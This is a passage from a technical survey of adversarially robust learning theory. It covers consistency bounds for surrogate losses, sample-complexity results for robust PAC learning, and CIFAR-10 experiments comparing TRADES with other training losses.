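where the square root counts as at most 1. Frank works out the case of two normal distributions with equal spread. With standard deviation 1, means 1 apart and a budget of 0.2, N(z) is at most about 27z. A hinge excess of 0.000006 then still allows an adversarial excess of about 0.23. The bound proves that the error converges to its minimum and limits how slowly this can happen, but its constants are too large for practical use. Frank describes the factor of 1/6 in z as an artefact of the proof. As the budget approaches half the distance between the means, N(z) grows and the bound fails, as it must, because the optimum is no longer unique.

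Frank notes that Li and Telgarsky (2023) proved a bound for convex losses when the learner can choose the threshold, the score at which the prediction changes, after training instead of fixing it at 0. The earlier example of touching intervals shows how this can help. There, a function with scores of −1, 0.01, −0.01 and 1 on successive stretches came within 1 per cent of the minimal hinge risk but had twice the minimal adversarial risk. With a threshold of 0.5, the same function predicts "positive" only above 1.1, and its adversarial risk is the minimum, 0.1.

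### Can anyone know the gap?

The main criticism of H-consistency bounds concerns the gap terms. Awasthi and colleagues call the gap a quantity that "we cannot hope to estimate or minimize". Calculating it requires the minimal risk within H, which is as hard to find as the best classifier. It also requires the conditional probabilities η(y|x), which are hard to estimate from a dataset of photographs because each image usually appears once, with one label. If the gap is large, a learner can reduce the surrogate estimation error to 0 and still have no useful guarantee.

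The form of Γ determines how much a gap loosens the bound. With the ρ-margin loss and k = 1, a leftover term of 0.01 adds 0.01 to the bound. With cross-entropy on clean data, the gap sits under the square root, so a gap of 0.01 alone allows an error of √0.02 ≈ 0.14.

Mao and colleagues reply that the gap never exceeds the approximation error, which older bounds already include, and can be much smaller. For example, suppose there are ten labels, each input has only one possible label, and scores must lie between −1 and 1. Suppose also that one function in H gives the true label 1 and all others −1 at every input. Its cross-entropy is ln(1 + 9e^(−2)) ≈ 0.80 everywhere, the lowest value possible in this score range. The gap is therefore 0, although the approximation error is about 0.80.

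They also show how to compare gaps without knowing them. They give an upper bound on the gap of each comp-sum loss when labels are certain and scores are limited in this way, and that bound never increases with τ. If the minimal sum-exponential risk is 3 and the limit on scores is large, the upper bounds are about 3, 1.39, 1 and 0.75 for the four losses in the earlier table. A larger τ therefore gives a smaller upper bound on the gap, but also a constant that grows with the number of labels.

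Mao and colleagues also claim that the gaps in their adversarial bounds are zero "in most common cases", which is harder to accept. On clean data, the gap is 0 for any H that contains the best possible predictor, but in the touching intervals the adversarial gap is γ even over H_all. The bound can still be useful there, because the surrogate has its own gap, which may cancel the adversarial one, as it does for the max loss over H_all. Within a restricted set the cancellation may be incomplete, and the theory does not specify how much of the gap remains.

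For the max, sum and constrained losses with the ρ-margin function, R_γ(h) ≤ R_S(h) holds without a gap term. If we can compute the worst loss in each ball, we can therefore estimate an upper bound on a classifier's adversarial risk from fresh examples. However, we cannot use this bound to determine how close the classifier comes to the best one in H.

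## Sample-size proofs: what finite data can deliver

An H-consistency bound compares risks over the whole data distribution, but a learner has only m examples from it. On these it can measure the empirical adversarial risk, the share of examples with ℓ_γ = 1. For a classifier fixed in advance, a few thousand examples bring this share close to the true adversarial risk. But training uses the examples to choose the classifier, so the classifier can do much better on them than on new ones. *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett, 2018) gives a typical case, in which adversarial training on CIFAR-10 reached about 96 per cent accuracy under attack on the training images and 47 per cent on the test images.

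Sample-size theorems give a number of examples that rules out such a failure. In the standard framework, probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, a learner succeeds if, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the examples, its classifier's adversarial risk is at most ε above the minimal adversarial risk of H. The same number of examples must suffice for every distribution. Theorists treat the realisable case, where the minimal adversarial risk of H is 0, separately from the general case.

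### A hypothesis set that no proper learner can handle

The obvious method is robust empirical risk minimisation, which chooses a classifier in H with the fewest adversarial errors on the sample. Adversarial training is a practical approximation of it. Robust empirical risk minimisation is a proper learner because its output belongs to H. An improper learner may output a classifier outside H, but its risk is still compared with the lowest adversarial risk in H.

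For two labels, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension d of H is the largest number of inputs that classifiers in H can label in every possible way. Thresholds on a line that predict "positive" to their right have d = 1. They can give a single input either label, but they can't label the left of two inputs positive and the right one negative. Without an adversary, H is learnable exactly when d is finite. Minimising the error on the sample then works with about d/ε examples in the realisable case, up to a logarithmic factor, and about d/ε² in general.

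This pattern fails for the adversarial loss. In *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019) start from 3m inputs whose perturbation balls do not overlap. Each classifier in their class H predicts "negative" at one off-centre point in each of m balls and "positive" everywhere else, so it is not robust at the centres of those balls. No two classifiers share a negative point. H therefore has VC dimension 1, because two points that are negative for the same classifier always get the same label, and any other two points are never both negative.

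Suppose the data are uniform on 2m of the 3m inputs and every label is positive. The classifier that spoils exactly the m unused balls has adversarial risk 0. A learner with m examples has seen at most m of the inputs in use, so it cannot tell which m of the remaining balls, of which there are at least 2m, are unused. A proper learner must still choose a classifier that spoils m balls. Averaged over the possible choices of the 2m inputs, at least m/2 of the spoilt balls belong to inputs in use, so the expected adversarial risk is at least 1/4. For some choice, the risk therefore exceeds 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. Joining such sets for every m gives a single hypothesis set of VC dimension 1 that no proper learner can learn, however many examples it has.

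Every classifier in the set for a given m has clean risk 0 on these data, so the difficulty comes entirely from the adversary. An improper learner can avoid it by predicting "positive" everywhere or by taking a majority vote of any three different classifiers in the set. At most one of the three is negative at any point, so the vote is always positive.

Montasser and colleagues also proved that some improper learner succeeds for every H with finite d and every choice of perturbation sets. Their learner trains robust minimisers on small parts of the sample and combines them by boosting. Up to logarithmic factors, it needs d·d*/ε examples in the realisable case, where d* is the dual VC dimension, the largest number of classifiers in H whose predictions take every possible pattern as the input varies. For linear classifiers d* is of the same order as d, but it can be as large as 2^(d+1) − 1.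 With d = 10, d* can reach 2,047, making the bound about 2,000 times larger than in ordinary learning.

Proper learning can fail even when the target is slightly weaker. *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* (Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner, 2025) compares the learner at budget γ with the best classifier in H at a somewhat larger budget. Even for Euclidean balls, some hypothesis classes of VC dimension 1 have no proper learner in this sense. The paper's improper learner finds a robust minimiser for the larger budget, then predicts, at each point, the majority label in a small ball around that point. This smoothing removes isolated negative points like those in the 2019 construction. The number of examples the learner needs is linear in d but also grows with the number of input features.

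### Voting removes the extra cost

Two papers from 2026 showed that the exponential factor is unnecessary. Both use bagging, which trains many classifiers on random parts of the data and takes a vote. *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (Montasser, 2026) gave the realisable result in August. Hanneke and Shaeiri obtained it independently in September and also found the best rate for the general case. The table omits constants and the terms for the failure probability δ.

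| Theorem | Realisable case | General case |
|---|---|---|
| Montasser and colleagues, 2019 | d·d*/ε, with logarithmic factors | d·d*/ε², with logarithmic factors |
| Montasser, August 2026 | d/ε | d/ε², with logarithmic factors |
| Hanneke and Shaeiri, September 2026 | d/ε | d/ε² |

The bound in the last row matches the one for ordinary learning. No bound that holds for all perturbation sets can be lower, because the adversarial loss equals the ordinary loss when the set contains only x itself.

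Hanneke and Shaeiri's method, binomial bagging, trains one robust minimiser on each of the 2^m subsets of the sample, which amounts to keeping each example with probability 1/2, and predicts the majority label at each point. The proof for the realisable case counts leave-one-out errors. Example i counts as an error if, when the method is run on the other examples, the vote is wrong somewhere in the ball around x_i. The claim is that the number of errors, q, is at most 60d, whatever the sample size.

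For each failure i, fix one point z_i in the ball where the vote is wrong. At least half of the subsets that omit i give a classifier that is wrong at z_i, and these make up at least a quarter of all subsets. So, averaged over all subsets, the classifiers are wrong at at least q/4 of the q fixed points. No classifier can be wrong at more than q of them, so at least 1/16 of all subsets give classifiers that are wrong at q/5 points or more.

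Now consider the pattern of right and wrong answers that a classifier produces at the q points. A classical lemma by Sauer, Shelah and Perles limits the number of patterns that H can produce to (eq/d)^d when q is at least d. Some pattern with at least q/5 errors must therefore come from at least 2^m/(16(eq/d)^d) subsets. But a robust minimiser trained on a subset that contains example i is right throughout the ball around x_i, including at z_i. Every subset behind this pattern must therefore omit all the examples on which the pattern has an error, and at most 2^(m − q/5) subsets do so. Comparing the two counts gives

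2^(q/5) ≤ 16(eq/d)^d.

The left side grows exponentially in q and the right side only as a power of q, so the inequality fails for large q. For example, when d = 1 and q = 60, the left side is 4,096 and the right side is about 2,610.

The expected adversarial risk of the vote is at most 60d divided by the sample size, because a new example can be treated like one left out of the sample. Hanneke and Shaeiri turn this bound on the expected risk into one that holds with probability 1 − δ by taking a second vote over classifiers built from prefixes of the data of different lengths.

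The proof uses a single point z_i per ball, so the ball's size and shape don't matter. An adversary can attack one classifier by finding a point that it misclassifies, but to attack the vote it needs a single point that about half of the classifiers misclassify. In the 2019 construction, each classifier has its own weak points, so the individual classifiers are easy to attack but the vote is not.

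In the general case, there may be no classifier that is right on the whole sample, and a vote with a fixed threshold of one half is too crude. Hanneke and Shaeiri instead learn the threshold from held-out examples. Their excess adversarial risk is at most a constant times (√(R*·r) + r), where R* is the minimal adversarial risk of H and r = (d + ln(1/δ))/m. With r = 0.0001, the sum in parentheses is 0.0001 when R* = 0 and 0.0023 when R* = 0.05.

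### What the guarantee requires

The theorems assume an exact robust minimiser, although finding one is NP-hard even for polynomials of degree 2. The counting argument needs exactness because it uses the fact that a classifier is correct throughout the ball around every example it was trained on. Adversarial training does not guarantee this for a network. Hanneke and Shaeiri suggest testing whether votes over adversarially trained networks generalise better, which their theorem does not establish.

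The vote can also take a lot of computation. A random selection of subsets can replace all 2^m of them, and Montasser's version needs on the order of d* + ln(1/δ) calls to the minimiser. He also proved that a learner that works through such calls cannot avoid the dependence on d*. For every d and every sample size, there are hypothesis sets with VC dimension d and d* = 2^(d+1) − 1 on which any learner that makes fewer than d* calls has an adversarial risk above 1/5 with probability at least 1/3. In the proof, the classifiers the learner has received all agree on two particular points, while every other classifier, including the robust one, gives these points opposite labels. The learner cannot tell which of the two is positive. Ordinary learning needs far fewer calls, since a vote over three classifiers is enough.

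The output also lies outside H, so H-consistency bounds, which cover only classifiers in H, do not apply to it. For some hypothesis sets, a proper learner, which outputs a classifier in H, is enough. Linear classifiers are one example because, as Yin and colleagues note, Cullina and colleagues proved that an adversary does not raise their VC dimension. Hanneke and Shaeiri give a condition under which proper learners also work for other sets. Suppose that for any vote over classifiers in H, some member of H agrees with the vote wherever fewer than a share 1/k of the voters dissent. A proper robust learner then needs on the order of k·d·ln(k)/ε examples in the realisable case.

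Finite d is sufficient for robust learning but not necessary. If every ball covers the whole input space, only constant predictions can be robust, and very few examples are enough to choose among them, even when H contains every function and d is infinite. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, in *Adversarially Robust Learning* (2022), defined a dimension that takes the perturbation sets into account and determines exactly which combinations of H and perturbation sets are learnable. Montasser showed in 2026 that this dimension is at most a constant times d.

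The results above all use the corrupted-instance definition behind ℓ_γ. Under the error-region definition, which compares the prediction at x′ with the true label of x′, *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* shows that no guarantee can hold for all distributions. Even for natural distributions and simple hypothesis sets, the number of examples needed can grow exponentially with the number of bits the adversary may flip.

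### More than two labels

With c labels, two quantities replace the VC dimension. The graph dimension is the largest number of inputs that have a reference labelling such that, for every subset of them, some classifier in H agrees with the reference on that subset and disagrees with it on all the others. The Natarajan dimension uses two reference labellings that differ at every input, and the classifier must match one on the subset and the other on the rest. Both equal the VC dimension d when c = 2. In ordinary learning, the Natarajan dimension gives a lower bound on the number of examples needed and the graph dimension gives an upper bound. The graph dimension is at most 4.67 log₂ c times the Natarajan dimension.

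Xu and Liu (2022), in *On Robust Multiclass Learnability*, extend the 2019 construction to several labels and obtain a set of classifiers with graph dimension 1 that no proper learner can learn under attack. For positive results, they replace each classifier with one that makes the same prediction at x if the original is constant on the ball around x, and otherwise outputs a special label that is always wrong. The adversarial risk of the original equals the clean risk of the replacement, so the theorems for ordinary learning apply. The graph dimension of the replacements, called the adversarial graph dimension, gives an upper bound on the number of examples needed.

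For linear score functions without offsets, the adversary barely changes these dimensions. Xu and Liu prove that, with n features and c labels, the adversarial graph dimension is at least (n − 1)(c − 1) and at most of order cn·ln(cn), as in the clean case. With 1,000 features and ten labels, the lower bound is 8,991. In general, the number of examples that robust empirical risk minimisation needs is, up to constants, the adversarial graph dimension divided by ε².

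The 2026 theorems cover two labels, but the realisable counting argument extends to any number of labels if the graph dimension replaces d. When the most common vote at z_i is wrong, the true label has at most half of the votes, so at least half of the classifiers are wrong there, as with two labels. The lemma then counts patterns of agreement with fixed labels, and the graph dimension limits how many there can be. Bagging therefore learns even the set of graph dimension 1 that no proper learner can learn. The argument for the general case does not transfer so directly, because it relies on learning a threshold for a score between two labels.

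The graph dimension is probably not the right measure when the number of labels is unlimited. *Sample Complexity of Agnostic Multiclass Classification* (2025) shows that, in this setting, two other dimensions govern the number of examples needed, even without an adversary. An older multi-class bound, from Attias, Kontorovich and Mansour's *Improved Generalization Bounds for Robust Learning* (2018), assumes that the adversary has at most k possible inputs per example. For two labels, it requires a number of examples proportional to k·ln k. Under an L_∞ budget of 8/255, each of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR image can take up to 17 levels, so k is about 17^3072 and the bound is uninformative.

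### From a surrogate minimised on a sample to the adversarial risk

In practice, training minimises a surrogate loss on the sample. An H-consistency bound turns a guarantee for the surrogate into one for the adversarial loss. Let ĥ be the classifier in H with the lowest empirical surrogate risk, and suppose that the empirical and true surrogate risks differ by at most D for every classifier in H. The true surrogate risk of ĥ is then at most 2D above the minimum, because the error D can enter once for ĥ and once for the best classifier. Inserting this in the general theorem with the function Γ gives

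R_γ(ĥ) − R*_γ ≤ Γ(2D + M_S) − M_γ.

Zhong carries out this chain for the ordinary zero-one loss, and *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (2025) does so for classifiers that may decline to answer. The same steps work for the adversarial loss when the surrogate is supremum-based and has a useful Γ.

A standard value for D comes from the Rademacher complexity ℜ of the losses. To compute it, multiply the loss on each training example by a random sign, +1 or −1, take the highest average that any classifier in H can reach, and average this over the signs. It measures how well the losses in H can match pure noise. For a loss between 0 and 1, such as the supremum-based ρ-margin loss, the bound that Yin and colleagues use, applied in both directions, gives with probability at least 1 − δ

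D ≤ 2ℜ + 3√(ln(4/δ)/(2m)).

With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the last term is 0.02. The estimation error of the surrogate can then be as much as 0.04 plus 4ℜ.

More data reduces D but not the gaps. In the earlier interval example with ρ = 0.5, the leftover term M_S − M_γ is 0.05 at any sample size. When the gaps vanish, the form of Γ determines how fast the bound shrinks. If ℜ falls like 1/√m, halving the bound takes four times as many examples with a linear Γ, as for the ρ-margin loss, and sixteen times as many with a square-root Γ, which Zhong finds for the usual smooth losses on clean data.

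For linear classifiers with two labels, the adversary never lowers ℜ, as Yin and colleagues proved for L_∞ attacks. The lowest margin in the ball is y(w · x) − γ‖w‖₁, and the second term adds at most γW₁/(2ρ√m) to ℜ, where W₁ is the largest L_1 norm that the weights may have. With 10,000 pixels, γ = 0.01, ρ = 1 and m = 10,000, this bound is 0.005 if the weights have L_2 norm at most 1, since their L_1 norm can then reach 100, but only 0.00005 if their L_1 norm is at most 1. They also show that a dependence on the number of features is unavoidable unless the L_1 norm is bounded, and they prove similar bounds for linear classifiers with several labels. For neural networks, they prove a lower bound that grows with the number of features.

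The chain cannot guarantee learning where proper learning fails, because ĥ belongs to H. If H has a classifier for every subset of the m balls in the 2019 construction, the adversarial losses of H can match any pattern of signs at the m inputs. Then ℜ is 1/2, D is at least 1, and the bound is vacuous.

### A distribution that needs more data

Schmidt and colleagues (2018) found a case in which robust learning needs more examples than ordinary learning. Their data consist of two spherical normal distributions, one per label, in n dimensions. A constant number of examples is enough to learn a good ordinary classifier. Montasser and colleagues report a lower bound of order √n/ln n on the number of examples needed under L_∞ attack, and Yin and colleagues give the order as √n.

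A small calculation shows where the need for extra data comes from. Suppose each of 10,000 features has mean +1 or −1, depending on the label, and standard deviation 5. A simple learner multiplies each training example by its label, averages the results to get a weight vector w, and predicts the sign of w · x. The table gives its approximate accuracy on new data.

| Training examples | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under L_∞ attack, γ = 0.5 |
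|---|---|---|
| 1 | above 99.9% | below 0.1% |
| 4 | above 99.9% | 30% |
| 9 | above 99.9% | 99% |
| 25 | above 99.9% | above 99.9% |

With one example, w is mostly noise, but the errors in its 10,000 coordinates largely cancel in the sum w · x. The L_∞ adversary subtracts γ‖w‖₁, where the errors add up.

The 2026 theorems compare worst cases, so they do not contradict this. Linear classifiers in 10,000 dimensions have a VC dimension of about 10,000, so at ε = 0.01 the bound d/ε is about a million examples, up to constants, with or without an adversary. Some distributions do need that many. The normal distributions need far fewer, and fewer still without an adversary. An adversary can therefore increase the number of examples needed for one distribution without increasing the bound over all distributions. For the same reason, the 2026 result does not predict how much more data a particular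 image dataset will need.

### Estimating the minimal risk itself

Sampling error also affects the lower bounds computed on datasets. *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training*, by Kim and Kwon (September 2026), proves a central limit theorem for the minimal adversarial risk of a finite sample. For m random examples, the difference between this risk and its own expected value, multiplied by √m, approaches a normal distribution with mean 0. Its variance is the variance of the optimal potential, a function that corresponds to the values q_v in the linear programme for datasets. Since the potential lies between 0 and 1, the standard error is at most about 0.5/√m, or 0.005 for 10,000 examples.

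This theorem describes how the sample value varies around its expected value, which may itself be below the true minimum. To centre the result on a population value, Kim and Kwon add random noise to the inputs and prove a second theorem for the minimal risk of the noisy distribution.

Neither theorem covers the ordinary ball, which sets a hard limit on the perturbation. Kim and Kwon replace that limit with a cost that rises smoothly with distance, such as a power of ‖x − x′‖/γ, because the minimal risk under the hard limit can jump when the data change slightly. In their example, three equally likely points in the plane, (0, 1), (1, 0) and (−1, 0), have different labels, and the L_1 budget is 1. All three balls contain the origin, so the minimal risk is 2/3. Moving the third point outwards by any distance, however small, separates its ball from the other two and lowers the risk to 1/3. The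 theorems also require the optimal potential to be unique, and Kim and Kwon prove uniqueness only for two labels, under conditions on the distributions.

Learning the optimal classifier is harder than estimating its risk. With the smooth cost, Kim and Kwon study the classifier that is best for a sample of m examples, chosen from all measurable classifiers. For inputs with n ≥ 3 features, they bound its expected excess risk by a constant times m^(−1/n). Halving this bound takes 1,024 times as many examples at n = 10, and 2^3072 times as many at the 3,072 features of a CIFAR image. If the data occupy a region of lower dimension, that dimension can replace n in the exponent.

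## Experiments: simulated data and trained image classifiers

Many of the sample-size theorems assume a learner that minimises the adversarial loss exactly, which nobody can do for a deep network. In experiments, researchers instead train a classifier with a surrogate loss and then estimate its adversarial risk. For most networks, this gives only a bound on the adversarial risk.

### How to measure the risk of a network

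An attack gives a lower bound on the adversarial risk over the test set. A certificate, which proves that no input in an image's ball gets a wrong label, gives an upper bound. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers, reports both attack and certificate results for a small network that labels 44.73 per cent of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly. At an L_∞ budget of 8/255, certificates cover 32.24 per cent of the images and attacks fail on 32.64 per cent, so the network's adversarial risk on the test set is between 67.36 and 67.76 per cent. The leaderboard describes no other entry as verifiably robust, so for the strongest networks it gives only the attack results.

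That figure depends on the attack. Projected gradient descent (PGD), a common choice, typically changes every colour value by 2/255 per step at this budget. AutoAttack, the standard test, runs four attacks, including improved versions of PGD, and counts an image as an error if any of them succeeds. Robust accuracy is the share of images still classified correctly. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reports that 40 steps of PGD give a robust accuracy about one percentage point higher than AutoAttack does, with much less computation.

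AutoAttack can also miss errors. RobustBench therefore records the lowest accuracy that any known attack has produced:

| Defence | AutoAttack accuracy | Accuracy under the strongest known attack |
|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All (2020) | 18.50% | 7.40% |
| Stable Neural ODE (2021) | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| MeanSparse (2024) | 75.28% | 73.10% |

A common cause is that the defence makes the gradient uninformative without removing the errors. For example, the defence in Wang's *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) makes a discrete choice inside the network. A small change to the input can switch that choice abruptly, so an attack that follows the gradient fails. Wang therefore also attacks similar networks without the discrete choice and tests the resulting images on the defended network.

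### Simulations with a known optimum

For linear score functions, the dual-norm formula gives the worst margin exactly, so a simulation can distinguish a fault in the loss from a fault in the attack. Awasthi and colleagues (2021) ran two such simulations with two labels, inputs in the plane, and L_2 balls. Each classifier has the form f(x) = w · x with ‖w‖₂ = 1, so it is determined by the direction of w. They estimated every risk from ten million random points, which makes sampling error negligible.

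In the first simulation, inputs are uniform on the unit circle and the budget is √2/2. Labels are positive on the right half of the circle and negative on the left half, except that 25% of the labels in the upper left quarter are flipped to positive. In the second simulation, the budget is 0.1, positive inputs are uniform on the vertical segment from (0.109, 0) to (0.109, 0.994), and negative inputs are uniform on the segment from (−0.109, −0.994) to (−0.109, 0). The table gives the direction that minimises each loss, as an angle from the horizontal axis, and that direction's adversarial risk.

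| Loss | Calibrated? | Circle: angle | Circle: risk | Segments: angle | Segments: risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial zero-one | – | 45° | 0.500 | 0° | 0 |
| Hinge | no | 8° | 0.526 | 78° | 0.08 |
| Logistic | no | 8° | 0.526 | 76° | 0.08 |
| Ramp | yes | 7° | 0.526 | 78° | 0.08 |
| Sigmoid | yes | 8° | 0.526 | 77° | 0.08 |
| ρ-margin, ρ slightly above 0.1 | yes | not tested | not tested | 0° | 0 |

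The ramp loss has the same shape as the ρ-margin loss but falls over a wider range of margins. The paper reports a risk of 0.070 for the hinge loss on the segments, but the hinge and ramp losses choose the same direction there, so their risks must be equal.

On the circle, all scores lie between −1 and 1, where the hinge loss is a straight line, so its minimiser points along the average of label times input. That average is proportional to (7, 1), which gives an angle of 8.1°. The adversarial loss at this budget is 0 only for correctly labelled inputs in the two sectors within 45° of w or of −w. The direction at 45° therefore has zero loss on exactly the two quarters of the circle without label noise. At 8.1°, one of the sectors extends 37° into the noisy quarter, where a quarter of the labels are wrong. This adds 37/360 · 1/4 ≈ 0.026 to the risk. The calibrated losses do no better than the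 convex ones, which is an example of calibration without consistency. Bao, Scott and Sugiyama had plotted the opposite result, and Awasthi and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to an incorrect value for the minimal adversarial risk.

On the segments, the best classifier has an adversarial risk of 0, yet minimizing four of the losses gives a nearly vertical direction. That direction has large margins on average but very small ones near the ends of the segments. The ρ-margin loss succeeds because its minimal risk is also 0. This requires ρ to be at most 0.109, while calibration requires ρ to exceed 0.1, so a user would have to know the data to choose ρ.

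The fixed length of w causes much of this failure. If w could have any length, w = (112, 0) would keep the worst margin in every ball at 112 · 0.009 ≈ 1.01, so the supremum-based hinge risk would be 0. The adversarial risk never exceeds that hinge risk, so minimising the hinge would also bring the adversarial risk to 0 on this distribution. The simulation is therefore weak evidence about networks whose scores can grow freely.

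Zhong uses a simulation to check whether an H-consistency bound can hold with equality. Inputs are numbers between −1 and 1, and the perturbation budget is 0.1. With probability 1/16 the input is 1 and the label negative, and with probability 1/16 the input is −1 and the label positive. Otherwise the label is negative and the input falls just below 0.1, at a typical distance set by a parameter σ. Zhong evaluates one linear function, h(x) = −5x, with the supremum-based ρ-margin (ρ = 1), hinge and sigmoid losses. Because the input determines the label, all three bounds reduce to adversarial risk ≤ surrogate risk.

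The function h correctly classifies every point in the balls around 1 and −1. Around the other inputs, the adversary can cross zero, so the adversarial risk is 7/8 = 0.875, and the ρ-margin risk is the same. The hinge risk is about 0.954 at σ = 0.01 and 0.883 at σ = 0.001. Both the hinge and sigmoid risks approach 0.875 as σ shrinks, so the constants in these bounds cannot be improved. But h is a fixed and very poor classifier on a distribution built for the purpose, so the result does not show what training would find.

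### The smooth loss against TRADES

The most direct test of a theoretically motivated loss on image classifiers dates from 2023, when Mao and colleagues compared their smooth adversarial comp-sum loss with TRADES, the method of Zhang and colleagues. The smooth adversarial comp-sum loss is a loss such as cross-entropy plus a penalty for score changes within the ball. The TRADES loss is the cross-entropy on the original image plus β times the largest change in the predicted probabilities within the ball, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

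The datasets were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers), each with an L_∞ budget of 8/255. The networks were wide residual networks, written WRN-n-k for n convolutional layers and a widening factor k. Mao and colleagues copied the training procedure of a 2020 study by Gowal and colleagues, including its 10-step PGD attack, and used no extra images. They set τ to 0.4 and report that other common values, including 1, gave similar results. Each entry below is the average accuracy over three runs, in per cent.

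| Dataset and network | TRADES: clean | PGD | AutoAttack | Smooth loss: clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WRN-70-16 | 85.34 | 57.90 | 57.05 | 86.16 | 59.35 | 57.77 |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-34-20 | 85.21 | 57.54 | 56.70 | 85.59 | 58.92 | 57.41 |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | 84.33 | 55.92 | 55.19 | 84.50 | 57.28 | 55.79 |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-70-16 | 60.56 | 31.39 | 29.93 | 63.10 | 33.76 | 31.05 |
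| SVHN, WRN-34-20 | 93.03 | 61.01 | 57.84 | 93.98 | 62.97 | 58.13 |

The smooth loss is ahead in every column. For the largest CIFAR-10 network, the AutoAttack difference of 0.72 points is several times the standard deviation between runs (0.17 for TRADES and 0.08 for the smooth loss). On SVHN the difference is 0.29 points, with standard deviations of 0.19 and 0.12, so chance could explain much of it.

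The smooth loss's advantage also shrinks by half or more under AutoAttack, the stronger attack. On CIFAR-10, the smooth loss leads by about 1.4 points under PGD but by 0.6 to 0.7 under AutoAttack. On SVHN, the lead falls from 2.0 points to 0.3. PGD therefore misses more errors on the networks trained with the smooth loss than on the others, so a comparison based on PGD alone would have overstated the benefit.

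Both methods had to deal with robust overfitting. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that robust test accuracy peaks just after the first reduction in the learning rate (at epoch 100 in its CIFAR-10 experiments) and then falls significantly as training continues. To limit the effect of this overfitting, Mao and colleagues tracked accuracy under PGD on 1,024 held-out images and kept the best version of each network. Without this step, a comparison of two losses could depend on when training stopped.

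The experiment isolates the effect of the loss better than most, because the two methods share their networks, data and optimiser. However, it does not test the H-consistency bound, which does not cover the loss with the experiment's settings, and a 10-step attack only approximates the supremum in the loss.

### Robust accuracy in 2026

In the April 2026 version of RobustBench, the leading CIFAR-10 classifier at 8/255 (Bartoldson et al., 2024) has a clean accuracy of 93.68 per cent and a robust accuracy of 73.71 per cent. No entry is more recent than 2024. The classifier's clean risk is 6.32 per cent and its boundary risk is at least 19.97 per cent, so errors that appear only under perturbation make up at least three quarters of its adversarial risk. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) describes MeanSparse as the most robust model, with 75.28 per cent robust accuracy under AutoAttack, but RobustBench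 ranks it second because a stronger attack lowers that figure to 73.10 per cent.

Robust training still lowers accuracy on clean images. Bunzel compared 96 of the 98 robust CIFAR-10 models in this category with ordinary networks of the same or a similar architecture, and the robust models were on average 7.6 points less accurate. This does not prove that robustness and accuracy conflict in principle, since a better training method might reduce the difference.

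The leading model uses TRADES with β = 5, 10-step PGD and 300 million synthetic images from generative models. Minimizing the TRADES loss is not guaranteed to minimize the adversarial zero-one risk, because the counterexample from the impossibility proofs, with a single input and two equally likely labels, also applies to it. In that example, the average cross-entropy is at least ln 2 and the Kullback–Leibler term is never negative, so the TRADES risk is at least ln 2. The functions that equal 1/n at the input and −1/n elsewhere approach this minimum for every β as n grows, but their adversarial risk stays at 1.

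A randomised classifier has reached a higher robust accuracy than the leaderboard figure. In *DIGN*, Ye, Wang and Zhou (2026) froze a small network trained with TRADES and inserted small trainable units before its activation functions. They trained these units with a TRADES-style loss while adding random noise to every input, and they also filtered the noisy image at test time. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 46.99 to 76.11 per cent on 9,000 test images, with a clean accuracy of 82.31 per cent.

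This number measures a different quantity from ℓ_γ. The adversary chooses one perturbation without knowing the noise, and the loss is the probability that the noisy prediction is wrong. If the worst perturbation fools the classifier on a fifth of the noise draws, the loss is 0.2. The noise is essential to the result. Without noise and filtering, the adapted network's robust accuracy was 37.38 per cent, lower than before the adaptation.

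The noise also makes the classifier harder to attack. Ye and colleagues found that the gradients for different noise draws are nearly orthogonal, so an attacker has to average many of them to find a useful direction. The squared error of this average falls only in inverse proportion to the number of draws. As the attacker averaged more draws, the accuracy of the version without filtering fell, while the filtered version was less affected over the range they tested. An attacker with more computing power might still push the accuracy below 76.11 per cent.

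### Does the choice of loss explain the progress?

Leaderboard entries differ in data, architecture and optimiser as well as loss, so their ranking cannot isolate the effect of the loss. Four CIFAR-10 results for the same architecture, WRN-28-10, allow a rough comparison. The first two come from Mao and colleagues and the others from RobustBench.

| Loss | Synthetic images | AutoAttack accuracy |
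|---|---|---|
| TRADES | none | 55.19% |
| Smooth adversarial comp-sum | none | 55.79% |
| TRADES (2023) | 20 million | 67.31% |
| Decoupled Kullback–Leibler (2024) | 20 million | 67.73% |

Changing the loss adds about half a point in each pair, whereas the results with synthetic images are about 12 points higher, though some of that gain may come from other changes in training. The pattern still fits the sample-size results, in which robust learning can need far more data than ordinary learning. It also fits robust overfitting, a failure to generalise from the training images.

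Data and computation have limits too. Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of different sizes on datasets of different sizes and fitted the formula

loss = A/N^a + B/D^b + E,

where N is the number of network parameters, D is the number of training images and the other letters are fitted constants. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, but E remains. Even for synthetic images of perfect quality, the fitted curve levels off at a robust accuracy of about 90 per cent. They estimate that reaching this level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, against just over 10²¹ for their best model.

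In a small study with human participants, about 10 per cent of the attacked images no longer fitted their original label. Part of the remaining error therefore comes from the definition of the loss, which requires the original label throughout the ball. The computed lower bounds do not reflect this problem and are 0 for pairs of CIFAR-10 classes at this budget, because they depend only on distances between images in the dataset.

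There are several possible explanations for why a loss without a general guarantee trains the strongest models. The impossibility proofs cover all distributions, and photographs may be an easier case. Most photographs have a clear label, and Zhong proves that under Massart's noise condition the supremum-based hinge loss does have an H-consistency bound for two labels. If the conditional probability of a label is always at least α away from 1/2, the factor in front of the surrogate terms is

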